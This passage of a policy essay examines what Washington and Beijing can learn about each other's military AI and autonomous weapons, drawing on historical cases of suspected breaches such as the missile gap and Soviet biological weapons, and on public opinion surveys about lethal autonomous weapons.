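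- How have governments and the public reacted when they suspected a breach? Advocates of preparing early expect a rival to hold back when it sees strength, while those who fear a spiral expect it to answer in kind.
- What does a state gain, and what does it risk, by removing human control? If the gain is large, promises about conventional weapons will not hold. If it is small, there is less reason to hurry.
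- Could anyone detect a breach, and if not, what could take the place of detection? Those who refuse to be bound make this their condition for accepting limits, and those who want an agreement have to show either that they can meet the condition or that some limits can do without it.

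## What Washington and Beijing can learn about each other's military AI

American officials can describe China's nuclear forces in some detail. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the latest edition of a report that Congress requires every year, estimates that China has probably loaded more than 100 missile silos in three fields. It adds that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. The report contains less about AI in Chinese weapons, and much of that comes from manufacturers' advertising at an air show.

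Satellites can photograph missile silos repeatedly because silos take a long time to build and don't move. A drone's autonomy depends on its software, which an operator could change between satellite passes. Even for missiles, a count doesn't show how many can be launched. The Pentagon links corruption in Chinese procurement to faulty lids on some silos, which may have prevented launches.

Much of the technology also has civilian uses. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) often could not tell whether the Chinese military wanted ocean-monitoring software for research, safety or war, because tracking migrating fish is much like tracking submarines. In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) acknowledged that such dual-use technology makes it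 harder to detect new nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Those weapons require unusual materials, but a targeting program needs data, chips and engineers, which civilian companies use too.

The PLA has looked into running commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, on isolated internal networks, according to a report by two US House committees (summarised in ChinaTechNews, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns*, 2026). Even the company that made a model cannot see what the PLA does with it on such a network.

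### What each source can show

Most of the ways an intelligence service can study a rival's weapons reveal more about what the weapons can do, or what the rival wants, than about whether the rival is keeping to a limit.

| Source | Capability | Intention | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Numbers, factories, bases | Preparations for an attack | Nothing about software |
| Intercepted messages | Test results and complaints | Orders and plans | An order to change modes, if it goes over a network |
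| Spies and hacking | Code, test data, manuals | Leaders' instructions | The best evidence, if the spy is reliable |
| Procurement notices | What the military lacks | Priorities | Almost nothing |
| Journals and doctrine | Admitted weaknesses | Ideas under discussion | Almost nothing |
| Exercises and parades | What the military can do, or wants others to believe | The kind of war it expects | Little, since the operator may be out of sight |
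| Captured or exported equipment | Sensors, chips, sometimes code | Little | Whether an autonomous mode exists, but not whether anyone uses it |

In November, satellite pictures showed about 279 military aircraft at airfields in western China, apparently for a large unannounced exercise, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported. An American consultancy argued that China was preparing to mass-produce its J-20 stealth fighter, partly on the basis of pictures of a Chengdu aircraft factory that expanded between 2019 and 2024, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026). Such pictures cannot show whether a drone parked at an airfield is allowed to attack without human approval.

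The public learns little about what intercepts and spies produce, but the case of Taiwan suggests how much secret intelligence can reveal. William Burns, a former director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had told his army to be ready by 2027. The Pentagon's report concludes that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of that year. In March 2026, however, the American intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline. These statements are compatible, because an army can be ready for a war that its government has not decided to start. Washington has probably put more effort into this question than into any other about the PLA, and it still cannot say whether China will attack. Far fewer people would need to know about an order to switch on a drone's autonomous mode than about an invasion, so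 American intelligence would have fewer chances to detect it.

The United States has no wreckage from a war with China to examine. Chinese exports might partly make up for this, because China has sold armed drones to Egypt, Iraq, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates, whose armed forces also work with the American military. But the PLA may run different software on its own drones than on the exported ones.

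People who encounter Chinese forces are another source of information. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) draws on first-hand accounts from sailors, aircrew and soldiers of the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere. These witnesses can judge how well a Chinese pilot flies or a ship's crew works together, but they are less able to judge a drone because they cannot tell whether someone is steering it remotely.

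The two militaries could also learn about each other's AI by talking. The Pentagon believes that Beijing values working-level meetings partly because they help it gauge American intentions. Yet in late 2024 the PLA turned down a meeting with the defense secretary and ignored a request for a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Pentagon officials concluded that China uses military contacts to reward or punish Washington. If so, these contacts will tend to stop when relations are bad, which is when both sides need them most.

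### What American agencies say about the PLA

The Pentagon's most useful findings on Chinese military AI concern the air show at Zhuhai in November 2024. Chinese companies displayed truck-mounted drone launchers, aircraft that could release swarms, and a model of a two-seat J-20 designed to direct drones flying beside it. Pentagon analysts judged the AI features to be either "aspirational" claims or modest abilities for narrow tasks. Manufacturers said several unmanned systems used AI to navigate and coordinate, but these generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

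This is fairly good evidence that most of the drones on display could not have crossed a red line against machines choosing their own targets. It does not show that China was holding back, because a government's promise not to use a weapon it cannot yet build is no evidence of what it will do later.

The Pentagon report is also old for such a fast-moving subject. It came out in December 2025, and most of its evidence on AI is from 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a newer account in November 2026. According to the Syrian state news agency SANA, the commission reported that PLA exercises that year had used AI to recognise targets, distribute fire among weapons and support commanders' decisions. China also displayed Atlas, a system for launching AI-assisted drone swarms, and Jiutian, a large drone that can release and coordinate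 smaller ones. Distributing fire is close to the decision that the red lines are meant to protect, but an observer who sees that software assigned the targets may still not know whether an officer had to approve them.

The intelligence agencies' broader assessment, from March 2026, calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and says Beijing aims to replace the United States as world leader in the field by 2030. It describes the PLA's progress on the forces it would need to seize Taiwan as probably "steady but uneven", a judgement that covers much more than AI. The chapter on AI discusses talent, data, money and chips, but not whether China is keeping to its declared limits on autonomous weapons. The classified version may do so. The best public American evidence concerns the PLA's capabilities and aims, so the fear that China is secretly breaching those limits remains largely untested.

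### The PLA's requests to companies

Probasco and colleagues provide the most detailed public evidence of what the PLA wants. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (notices inviting companies to bid) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, used a model to translate them, and then read a large subset themselves, checking it against the Chinese text.

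One of the notices was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Others were for software to find submarines in sonar data, work out a satellite's orbit, or predict how political events would develop. Another was for a library of images, video and sound for making deepfakes. Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting and expected some to fail.

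Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, locating and tracking targets, and a few concerned assessing the damage afterwards. So they are largely requests for decision support, which neither country's rules on autonomous weapons cover. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, but China may still be building some, because the researchers could see only unclassified notices and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies.

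They acknowledge that they do not know whether any project produced a working system, or whether the PLA adopted it. They could not count the notices by task, because some were vague and others covered several tasks. The Chinese word for "target" (目标) can also mean an object that a sensor is looking for, so a request for "target detection" in space may have nothing to do with weapons. When it was unclear whether a space or cyber project used AI, they usually included it. That is reasonable in a study of what the PLA might be interested in, but an official who used the same list to decide whether China had broken a limit would raise many false alarms, with the effects shown in the invented example above.

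The study also suggests that the PLA might rely on machines more than other militaries do because its leaders see AI that advises commanders as a way to make up for officers whose judgement they do not trust. An army with that motive could keep a person in the loop and still expect them to follow the software's recommendations. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too much on such systems could make miscalculation and escalation more likely, and they urge Washington to discuss the systems with Beijing even though binding agreements are unlikely.

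### What Chinese insiders complain about

Chinese officers and researchers have described several of these weaknesses themselves. Military researchers complained that the PLA lacked people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing propaganda for foreigners, according to an earlier Pentagon report quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). The Pentagon thought generative AI might fill the gap. The commission found that Chinese researchers regard a shortage of varied, realistic data as an obstacle to building unmanned systems that can recognise what they see, and that the performance of Russian drones in Ukraine may help supply that data. Chinese officials also use the phrase "peace disease" about their army, which has not fought a major war since 1979.

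In March 2024, General He Weidong, then a vice chairman of China's Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, criticised poor equipment and false reports sent to the commission's leaders. Such reports could mislead both China's leaders and foreign spies who read them. A year later General He was reportedly detained in a corruption inquiry, so he may have had personal motives for the criticism.

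Complaints like these are more reliable evidence than boasts, because people rarely invent weaknesses to impress a foreign enemy. Researchers may still exaggerate weaknesses to get funding, and one who says that the PLA lacks data is often also asking for a project to collect it. The complaints also go out of date. Commercial language models have probably solved much of the translation problem since the researchers raised it.

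Foreigners are losing access to this material. In spring 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, cut many foreign universities off from some of its collections, including dissertations and conference papers. That May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing was restricting foreign access to Chinese data partly because American research institutes had used public Chinese sources in reports on sensitive subjects. The procurement notices that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online either. Because the material is sensitive, Probasco and colleagues also left out references to individual documents, so other researchers cannot easily check their reading.

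These restrictions may make China look more dangerous than it is. Beijing still wants foreigners to see its parades, where it presents its forces at their best. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the September 2025 parade, which focused on drones and robotic vehicles, including combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. Chinese experts admit what does not work in journals, dissertations and tenders. American analysts who can see the parades but not these documents have less evidence against worst-case assumptions.

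### How far ahead the United States thinks it is

After the September 2026 summit, Trump claimed a US lead of at least a year, "maybe a year and a half", and said some people put it at two years, CBS News reported. He gave the lead as his reason for not opening up American AI.

He did not explain what he was measuring. Figures of this kind usually measure how long a Chinese company takes to match the test results of the best American general-purpose model. The answer depends on which tests and models the comparison includes, and on whether it counts unreleased models. It is little help in judging whether a drone can tell a tank from a tractor, because the software on a drone is usually a much smaller program trained on different data.

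Pentagon officials wrote that Chinese language models narrowed the gap with the leading American ones in 2024. CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the US military, finds in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) that China has largely lagged behind the leading powers in drones, especially in research on swarms. Probasco and colleagues agree that China trails in the most advanced models, but warn that better models will not necessarily lead the American military to make better use of AI. A Chinese unit that installs a weaker model in four months may be ahead of an American unit still waiting for a stronger one.

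Spending is no better as a measure. The Long Term Strategy Group, a consultancy in Washington, estimates that China spent $158 billion buying military equipment in 2024 and the United States $152 billion, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Those totals cover all equipment, including ships, missiles and aircraft. The article also cites a 2020 CSET estimate that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That is about one percent of China's 2024 equipment total, but the estimate is too old to be a reliable guide to the PLA's AI spending now.

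In 2023 CNAS asked Washington for a net assessment of China's military AI, which would compare how the two forces would fare against each other rather than list what one of them owns. The public figures do not provide that comparison. Even if Trump's estimate is right about models, a commander could not use it to predict which side would win a battle between drones.

### The view from Beijing

Chinese analysts can read far more about American military AI than Americans can read about China's. The United States publishes Directive 3000.09, and its auditors and members of Congress criticise military projects in public. The Pentagon also names its suppliers. In December 2025 it announced that its staff could use Google's Gemini on a new platform, GenAI.mil, with Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, to follow in early 2026 for sensitive but unclassified work. PLA buyers have asked for software to collect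 such material. The notices that Probasco and colleagues read include requests for tools to sift foreign policy changes, laboratory research and think tank reports, and to write weekly and monthly summaries automatically.

Some Chinese researchers also know American AI from using it. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, that they had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to help train AI for defence. That gives them some idea of how the models behave, although versions made for the Pentagon may behave differently.

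Espionage is another source of information. In January 2024 an American court sentenced a Navy sailor who had sold a Chinese intelligence officer information about exercises, a radar system and infrastructure. Later that year, prosecutors charged two soldiers with conspiring to send defence information to people in China, including hard drives marked secret and top secret. American authorities also accused two Chinese hackers of stealing data from defence contractors, universities and others between 2011 and 2024. None of these cases is known to have involved the software of an autonomous weapon, but they show that China can obtain material that the United States tries to protect.

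The information Washington withholds is mostly about what it will allow its weapons to do. It has not released the 2026 targeting doctrine that foresees completely autonomous systems, the results of the reviews that its autonomous weapons must pass, or the classified annex to Trump's June memorandum on AI. So Beijing can probably form a reasonable view of American capability, but the rules and how they are applied stay partly hidden. The doctrine is unclassified, and publishing it would be an easy way to keep Chinese analysts from relying on garbled press summaries such as Sputnik's.

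Chinese writers tend to see American military AI as a threat. The scholars discussed earlier feared that it might encourage a nuclear first strike. CNA's analysts studied Chinese writings on drone swarms from 2019 to 2024 and found that the PLA intended to speed up its work on uncrewed systems partly because it felt threatened by American advances. This is some of the best public evidence that one side's progress spurs the other, though it shows the reasons Chinese authors gave, not why leaders approved the money.

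American intelligence agencies also try to work out what Beijing fears. They think Chinese officials probably worry that Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, would make Washington quicker to start military action in a crisis. They warn that making American satellites safer and more capable will create a security dilemma for competitors, who will probably respond with new weapons. So the American government recognises that its own actions can create this dilemma, at least in space. But these are American guesses, and Chinese officials who want limits on Golden Dome have a reason to exaggerate their fears.

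The PLA's interest in software that analyses the news adds another risk. Probasco and colleagues argue that if China comes to depend on such systems to interpret events, Washington may have to rethink how it sends signals. A human analyst can recognise "speed wins" as a slogan for a domestic audience, but a program that counts statements of hostile intent might not. The officers who read its summary may never see the original statement.

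### Does each side overestimate the other?

There is no publicly documented case of Washington or Beijing greatly overestimating the other's military AI. The best-known American error about a rival's weapons, the missile gap of the late 1950s, concerned Soviet missiles, which satellites could eventually count. Pentagon analysts avoided the closest AI equivalent, which would have been believing the advertising at the Zhuhai air show.

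Interested parties sometimes exaggerate. In December 2026 Trump wrote that China was spending over $4 trillion on its military, including subsidies, while pressing Congress to approve $1.5 trillion for the US military. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Chinese military spending in 2025 at $336 billion, about a twelfth of his figure, and American spending at $954 billion. Three months earlier he had stressed how far ahead the United States was in AI. The two statements concern different things and could both be true, but each suited what he wanted at the time.

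The Long Term Strategy Group's study appeared during the same budget debate, which is a reason to check its method but does not by itself make its numbers wrong. Critics object that its adjustment for lower Chinese prices inflates Chinese spending, and Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, accuses it of exaggerating the threat. The dispute is hard to settle because Beijing publishes no detailed data on what its military pays.

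Calling a drone intelligent may help Chinese arms makers sell it, since they need customers and the Pentagon notes that some foreign buyers regard Chinese weapons as less reliable than others. China's government also exaggerates to frighten opponents. The Pentagon says that during exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024, Beijing used official accounts and fake ones posing as Taiwanese citizens to overstate what the PLA could do. An American analyst who believed those claims would help Beijing deter the United States and could give Washington a reason to build more weapons.

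The PLA also has reasons to hide its capabilities. Its leaders want weapons that bring decisive victory by surprise, which they call "assassin's mace" weapons, and they would not show these at an air show. American analysts could therefore be overrating the drones on display while missing a secret program. That danger is greater because the Pentagon's evidence is old.

The two sides probably err in different ways, though this is conjecture. Washington has thousands of Chinese procurement requests but few test results, so it is more likely to mistake something the PLA has asked for with something it has. Beijing can read many confident American statements but not the rules behind them, so it is more likely to assume that the Pentagon will use autonomy wherever it can. To partly address the American problem, Probasco and colleagues suggest continuing to track Chinese procurement over several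 years and looking for signs that units have put a system into service. This would help distinguish ambitions from capabilities if China leaves enough of the record online.

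## How states and publics have reacted to a suspected breach

A government that confuses the weapons a rival wants with the weapons it has may arm against a force that does not exist. The United States did roughly that in the late 1950s, when it feared that Soviet missiles would soon far outnumber its own. The spiral argument predicts that a frightened state will arm in response even when its fear is groundless. Four twentieth-century cases offer a partial test of this prediction.

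Only two of these cases, Soviet biological weapons and poison gas in the Second World War, involved an agreed limit. The first limit banned developing and stockpiling the weapons, and the second banned using them. The missile gap and the 1983 war scare involved no broken agreement, so they show how states react to a rival's apparent strength or plans rather than to a breach.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

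In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies could see little of Soviet territory and had to guess how many missiles would follow. In December 1957 they expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototypes at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958 they thought Soviet industry could have 100 ICBMs ready in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962, if Moscow decided to build that many.

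Americans compared estimates of future Soviet missile forces with the missiles their own country planned to build, and called the difference the missile gap. In its 1968 talking paper *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, the CIA blamed the belief in a gap on that comparison and on the shock of Soviet rocket tests and space flights, and conceded only that its estimates had "contributed". An agency explaining its own mistake has reason to spread the blame. But the comparison was poor, since it matched a guess about future Soviet forces with an American plan that Washington could change.

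British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but came closer to the truth about ICBMs because they began from different assumptions. They did badly on shorter-range missiles, so they were not simply better analysts. Soviet leaders also encouraged the American error, as when Nikita Khrushchev boasted about rocket production far beyond what his factories were achieving.

Satellite photographs ended the dispute over the missile gap. According to CHISE's encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who had firmly believed in the gap, went through pictures from the Corona satellites in January 1961. The pictures showed no launchers for the Soviet R-7 missile, which were so large that they would have been easy to spot. In February McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs, and in September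 a National Intelligence Estimate put the number of Soviet ICBMs at no more than 25.

US analysts were slow to revise their official estimates to match the evidence. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, supplied material on problems with Soviet missiles, submarines stuck in port and gaps in early-warning coverage. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, the June 1961 estimate stayed cautious because this material clashed sharply with what analysts expected and they were still unsure of Penkovsky. The official view was still partly wrong while Washington was deciding how to handle a crisis over Berlin.

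John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and as president he sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* credits better intelligence with "allowing policy makers to shift gears", but the build-up continued after the gap had been disproved, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false belief cannot explain the whole build-up, since the air force and many members of Congress wanted more missiles anyway.

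The Soviet reaction is easier to trace. In October 1961 Gilpatric said in a speech that the United States was well ahead. A year later Khrushchev was secretly installing missiles in Cuba, which many historians explain partly as an attempt to make up for Soviet weakness. Of the four cases, this comes closest to a full spiral, in which a mistaken fear helped produce a real imbalance and then a real crisis. It also counts against the hope that a rival will hold back when it hears of another state's strength, since Khrushchev's boasts gave Washington a reason to build faster.

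### Biological weapons after the 1972 ban

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union at first opposed a British proposal for a treaty against such weapons, but changed its position in 1971 and negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

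The Soviet Union had already decided to break the Biological Weapons Convention when it signed the treaty in 1972. In his 2014 congressional testimony, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg said that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a "massive expansion" of the offensive programme at the end of 1971. Moscow then hid the programme for decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated undertaken by any nation.

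Some Soviet officials apparently thought that the Americans were cheating too. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) summarises a history of the programme by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, another specialist in these weapons. They contend that American intelligence operatives spread false stories about a secret American programme that had survived Nixon's order, and that communist leaders believed them. The stories may have led Moscow to produce far more anthrax.

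The Soviet biological weapons programme began in the 1920s, so a deception operation after 1969 cannot explain why it existed. But the decision to expand it came in 1971, after Nixon's announcement, so the false stories could have affected the size of the expansion or how much of it went into anthrax. Leitenberg and Zilinskas write only that the deception "may have" had this effect. To show more, a historian would need records of Soviet leaders reading the stories and acting on them, and the programme's most important sites are still closed to outsiders. Soviet leaders, who were planning to cheat, may also have found it easy to believe that the United States was doing the same.

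The American reaction fits the spiral argument less well. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military plant and accused Moscow of violating the treaty, while Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Washington spent more on defences against germ weapons but did not restart its own offensive programme, even though its suspicion was correct. American officials had concluded a decade earlier that their nuclear weapons made germ weapons unnecessary for deterrence. In the terms of the invented example above, the United States lost little by keeping to the limit while its rival broke it.

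Defectors did most to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main institutes, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, a senior official, followed in 1992. By then the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 17 years. The work continued in Russia at least into the 1990s.

### The war scare of 1983

In the early 1980s Soviet intelligence began Project RYaN, an effort to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the steps leading up to the use of nuclear weapons. The exercise's fictional war began in Yemen and spread through Syria and Iran, according to *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles 2021). NATO was not planning to attack, but there is dispute over whether Soviet leaders feared that it was and whether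 they considered striking first.

Historians who think the danger was real rely largely on Western intelligence and on recollections from both sides. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* (Jones, 2008) describes a "dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation". *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, an article in The Conversation about a later book by Jones, gives much of the credit for avoiding disaster to Leonard Perroots, an American general who chose not to respond to warnings that Soviet forces had gone on high nuclear alert. A secret 1990 review for the White House, declassified in 2015, also treated the scare as genuine and dangerous.

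Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, disagrees, arguing that Project RYaN was nowhere near operational during Able Archer, so it could hardly have set off a panic, and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. This evidence bears more directly on Soviet thinking than an American report about aircraft on alert does, but it may still miss what a few leaders in Moscow said to each other.

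The two accounts can both be partly right. Some Soviet units may have raised their readiness as a precaution while their superiors expected nothing to happen, which would look alarming to an American officer and routine to a Soviet one. Even basic facts, such as the exercise's start date, took decades to settle. A letter to the journal Survival, which Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) reprints, used a newly released US Air Force report to correct an article that said the exercise started on November 2.

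Perroots's decision matters more to the spiral argument than exactly how afraid the Soviets were. If the alert was serious, an American counter-alert could have confirmed Moscow's suspicions, and the escalation stopped because Perroots did not treat a warning as a reason to act. If Miles is right, the Soviets were not afraid enough for a spiral to start. Either way, the episode is not an example of two frightened governments driving each other to the brink, and the exercise ended without anyone having to back down.

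### Poison gas that the main powers did not use

In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States all had large stocks of poison gas. Germany also had tabun and sarin, nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies had. The Nazi government murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its death camps, so moral objections cannot explain why it did not use gas on the battlefield against armies that could retaliate. According to an American army textbook quoted in Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017), nerve agents "might have altered the outcome" of the war.

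Winston Churchill warned that if Germany used gas, Britain would drench German cities with it on the largest possible scale, according to History Learning's *Poison Gas and World War Two*. Hitler was tempted to use tabun when the Red Army approached Berlin, but the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and Otto Ambros, an expert on nerve gas, talked him out of it by arguing that the Allies might have similar weapons, which they did not. Ambros also exaggerated the damage that Allied retaliation would do, according to Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen*. German leaders overestimated their rival, as the Americans did in the missile gap. The error encouraged restraint in Germany because it made using an existing weapon look more dangerous, whereas in 1958 it made building more weapons look more urgent to the Americans.

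Gas also had practical drawbacks. At the start of the war Germany could not yet deliver many of its newest agents, and it was winning without them. *The Nazis developed sarin gas but Hitler was afraid to use it* explains that German armies advanced quickly behind tanks and bombers, and that gas would have contaminated ground their own soldiers had to cross. Hermann Goering, who commanded the air force, testified at Nuremberg that the army depended so heavily on horses that Allied gas would have crippled its transport. He was on trial for his life, but the army did rely heavily on horses.

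The limit on gas was easy to recognise. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but not its possession, so states could keep stocks as a threat without breaking it. China's 2018 proposal would similarly let states build autonomous weapons. Schelling later pointed out that "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas a rule permitting some gas would have left each side guessing where the other would stop. Soldiers would normally notice a gas attack, so everyone would know that the limit had been broken.

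Historians cannot say how much each of these factors mattered. Zilinskas called the German restraint "a real mystery", and the University of Texas' *The Military Conflict* describes the usual explanations as speculative. Other wars give some evidence that the ability to retaliate matters. Japan used gas in China, which could not reply in kind. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s against royalist forces that had none, but according to The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)*, neither side used it in the 1973 war between Israel and a coalition of Arab states. This pattern supports the view that a state should keep some ability to respond to a breach, but not that it should cross the line first.

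### Whether a rival's weapons change public opinion

Governments need at least the public's acquiescence to abandon a limit. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, most Americans opposed fully autonomous weapons. Members of the military and veterans opposed them even more than civilians did, Good Authority reported.

In his 2016 article *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*, Horowitz tested how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons was. Among American respondents given no prompting, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Support was higher among those who first read, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. In a talk covered in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral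 qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology.

In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that leading questions produce the answers they suggest. Horowitz had tested reasons to like the weapons but none to fear them, such as civilian deaths or robots running out of control. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had wanted to find the limits of an opposition Carpenter had already shown, and claimed only that it was "contextual". He also noted that he had used a convenience sample rather than a representative one. Both approaches have merit, since Carpenter's records what people think before anyone argues with them, while Horowitz's is closer to what happens when a government tells its citizens that a rival has gone ahead. But his results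 fit the claim that opposition is "contextual" better than the claim that it would "go away".

Two later polls put a number on the change:

| Survey of Americans | Position | No rival mentioned | Rivals developing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 2018, AI for warfare | Support | 30% | 45% |
| | Oppose | 39% | 25% |
| Gallup, 2025, AI-enabled weapons | Support | 39% | 53% |
| | Oppose | 48% | 32% |

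Gallup questioned 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works to keep the United States ahead in technology. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that the second question was about other nations developing the weapons first. The Axios headline *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) is therefore more specific than the question. Strong support rose by 13 points, to 25 percent. In both polls, mentioning a rival moved about one respondent in seven into support, a substantial change, though many people did not change their view. Both polls asked about developing weapons, and a person can favour that without wanting the weapons used.

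*AI on the Battlefield?* reports an experiment within a 2025 survey of 2,500 Americans. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents learned that rivals were already developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. Fear cannot easily explain the effect of allies. Some respondents may have taken the news as a sign that such weapons were becoming normal. If so, each state's programme would give people elsewhere a reason to support one. Competition from other countries did not change support for global limits.

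Americans seem able to want both the weapons and a ban on them. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults who read arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Most found it convincing that American restraint could give enemies the upper hand. Even so, 74 percent favoured a treaty with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 percent in 2024. Mentioning an enforcement agency probably helped, because it partly addresses the worry about cheating.

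Many Americans support researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (ITIF, 2026) reports a survey of 1,976 American adults in which 49 percent chose this option, while 21 percent would both develop and deploy the weapons. When asked about research to defend against enemies who might use such weapons, 71 percent backed it even if the United States chose not to deploy its own. Research without deployment is close to the hedge that some American officials favour, and it stops well short of fielding weapons in advance.

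### Chinese and military respondents

Evidence from China is thinner. In a 2018 Ipsos poll, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Chinese respondents were more likely than Americans both to support using lethal autonomous weapons in war (32 percent to 24 percent) and to oppose it (60 percent to 52 percent).

In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were the most supportive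 of using autonomous weapons overall.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The lowest-rated use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The survey item described a defensive weapon, and respondents would probably have rated one that seeks out targets even lower.

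People who saw AI as more dangerous were slightly more supportive of military AI, with each extra point of perceived risk associated with 0.10 of a point more support. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that this could be the security dilemma operating in individuals, since people who think AI is powerful and expect other states to use it may feel that their own country needs it. It could also be that some people just see AI as important in every way, good and bad. One survey taken at a single time cannot separate the two explanations.

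Distrust of a particular country mattered little to support for the weapons. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, each point less trust in Russia was associated with about 0.05 of a point more support. Trust in China made no clear difference in any country, including the United States. The jumps of 14 or 15 points in American polls seem to come more from being told that a rival is building the weapons than from disliking that rival. An official who announces a suspected breach could move opinion much further than years of general hostility have.

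None of these surveys told Chinese respondents that the United States already had autonomous weapons, although that experiment would provide the best evidence about a spiral. The main survey of senior American officers has a similar gap. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI that advises on strategy. They trusted it more when humans kept some control, when it had no lethal purpose, and when international rules governed it. These officers would be among those asked to carry out any order to remove human control, and their answers suggest that some would resist, at least while no rival was known to have removed it.

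### How closely the cases fit military AI

The mistaken belief in a missile gap arose much as current suspicions have. Analysts knew what Soviet industry could do, heard Soviet leaders boast and assumed the rest. The 1958 figures were not based on actual missiles, and President Trump's claim that competitors show little regard for human oversight has no published evidence behind it. Satellites settled the question of Soviet missiles in under four years, but a mistaken belief about autonomous modes could last much longer.

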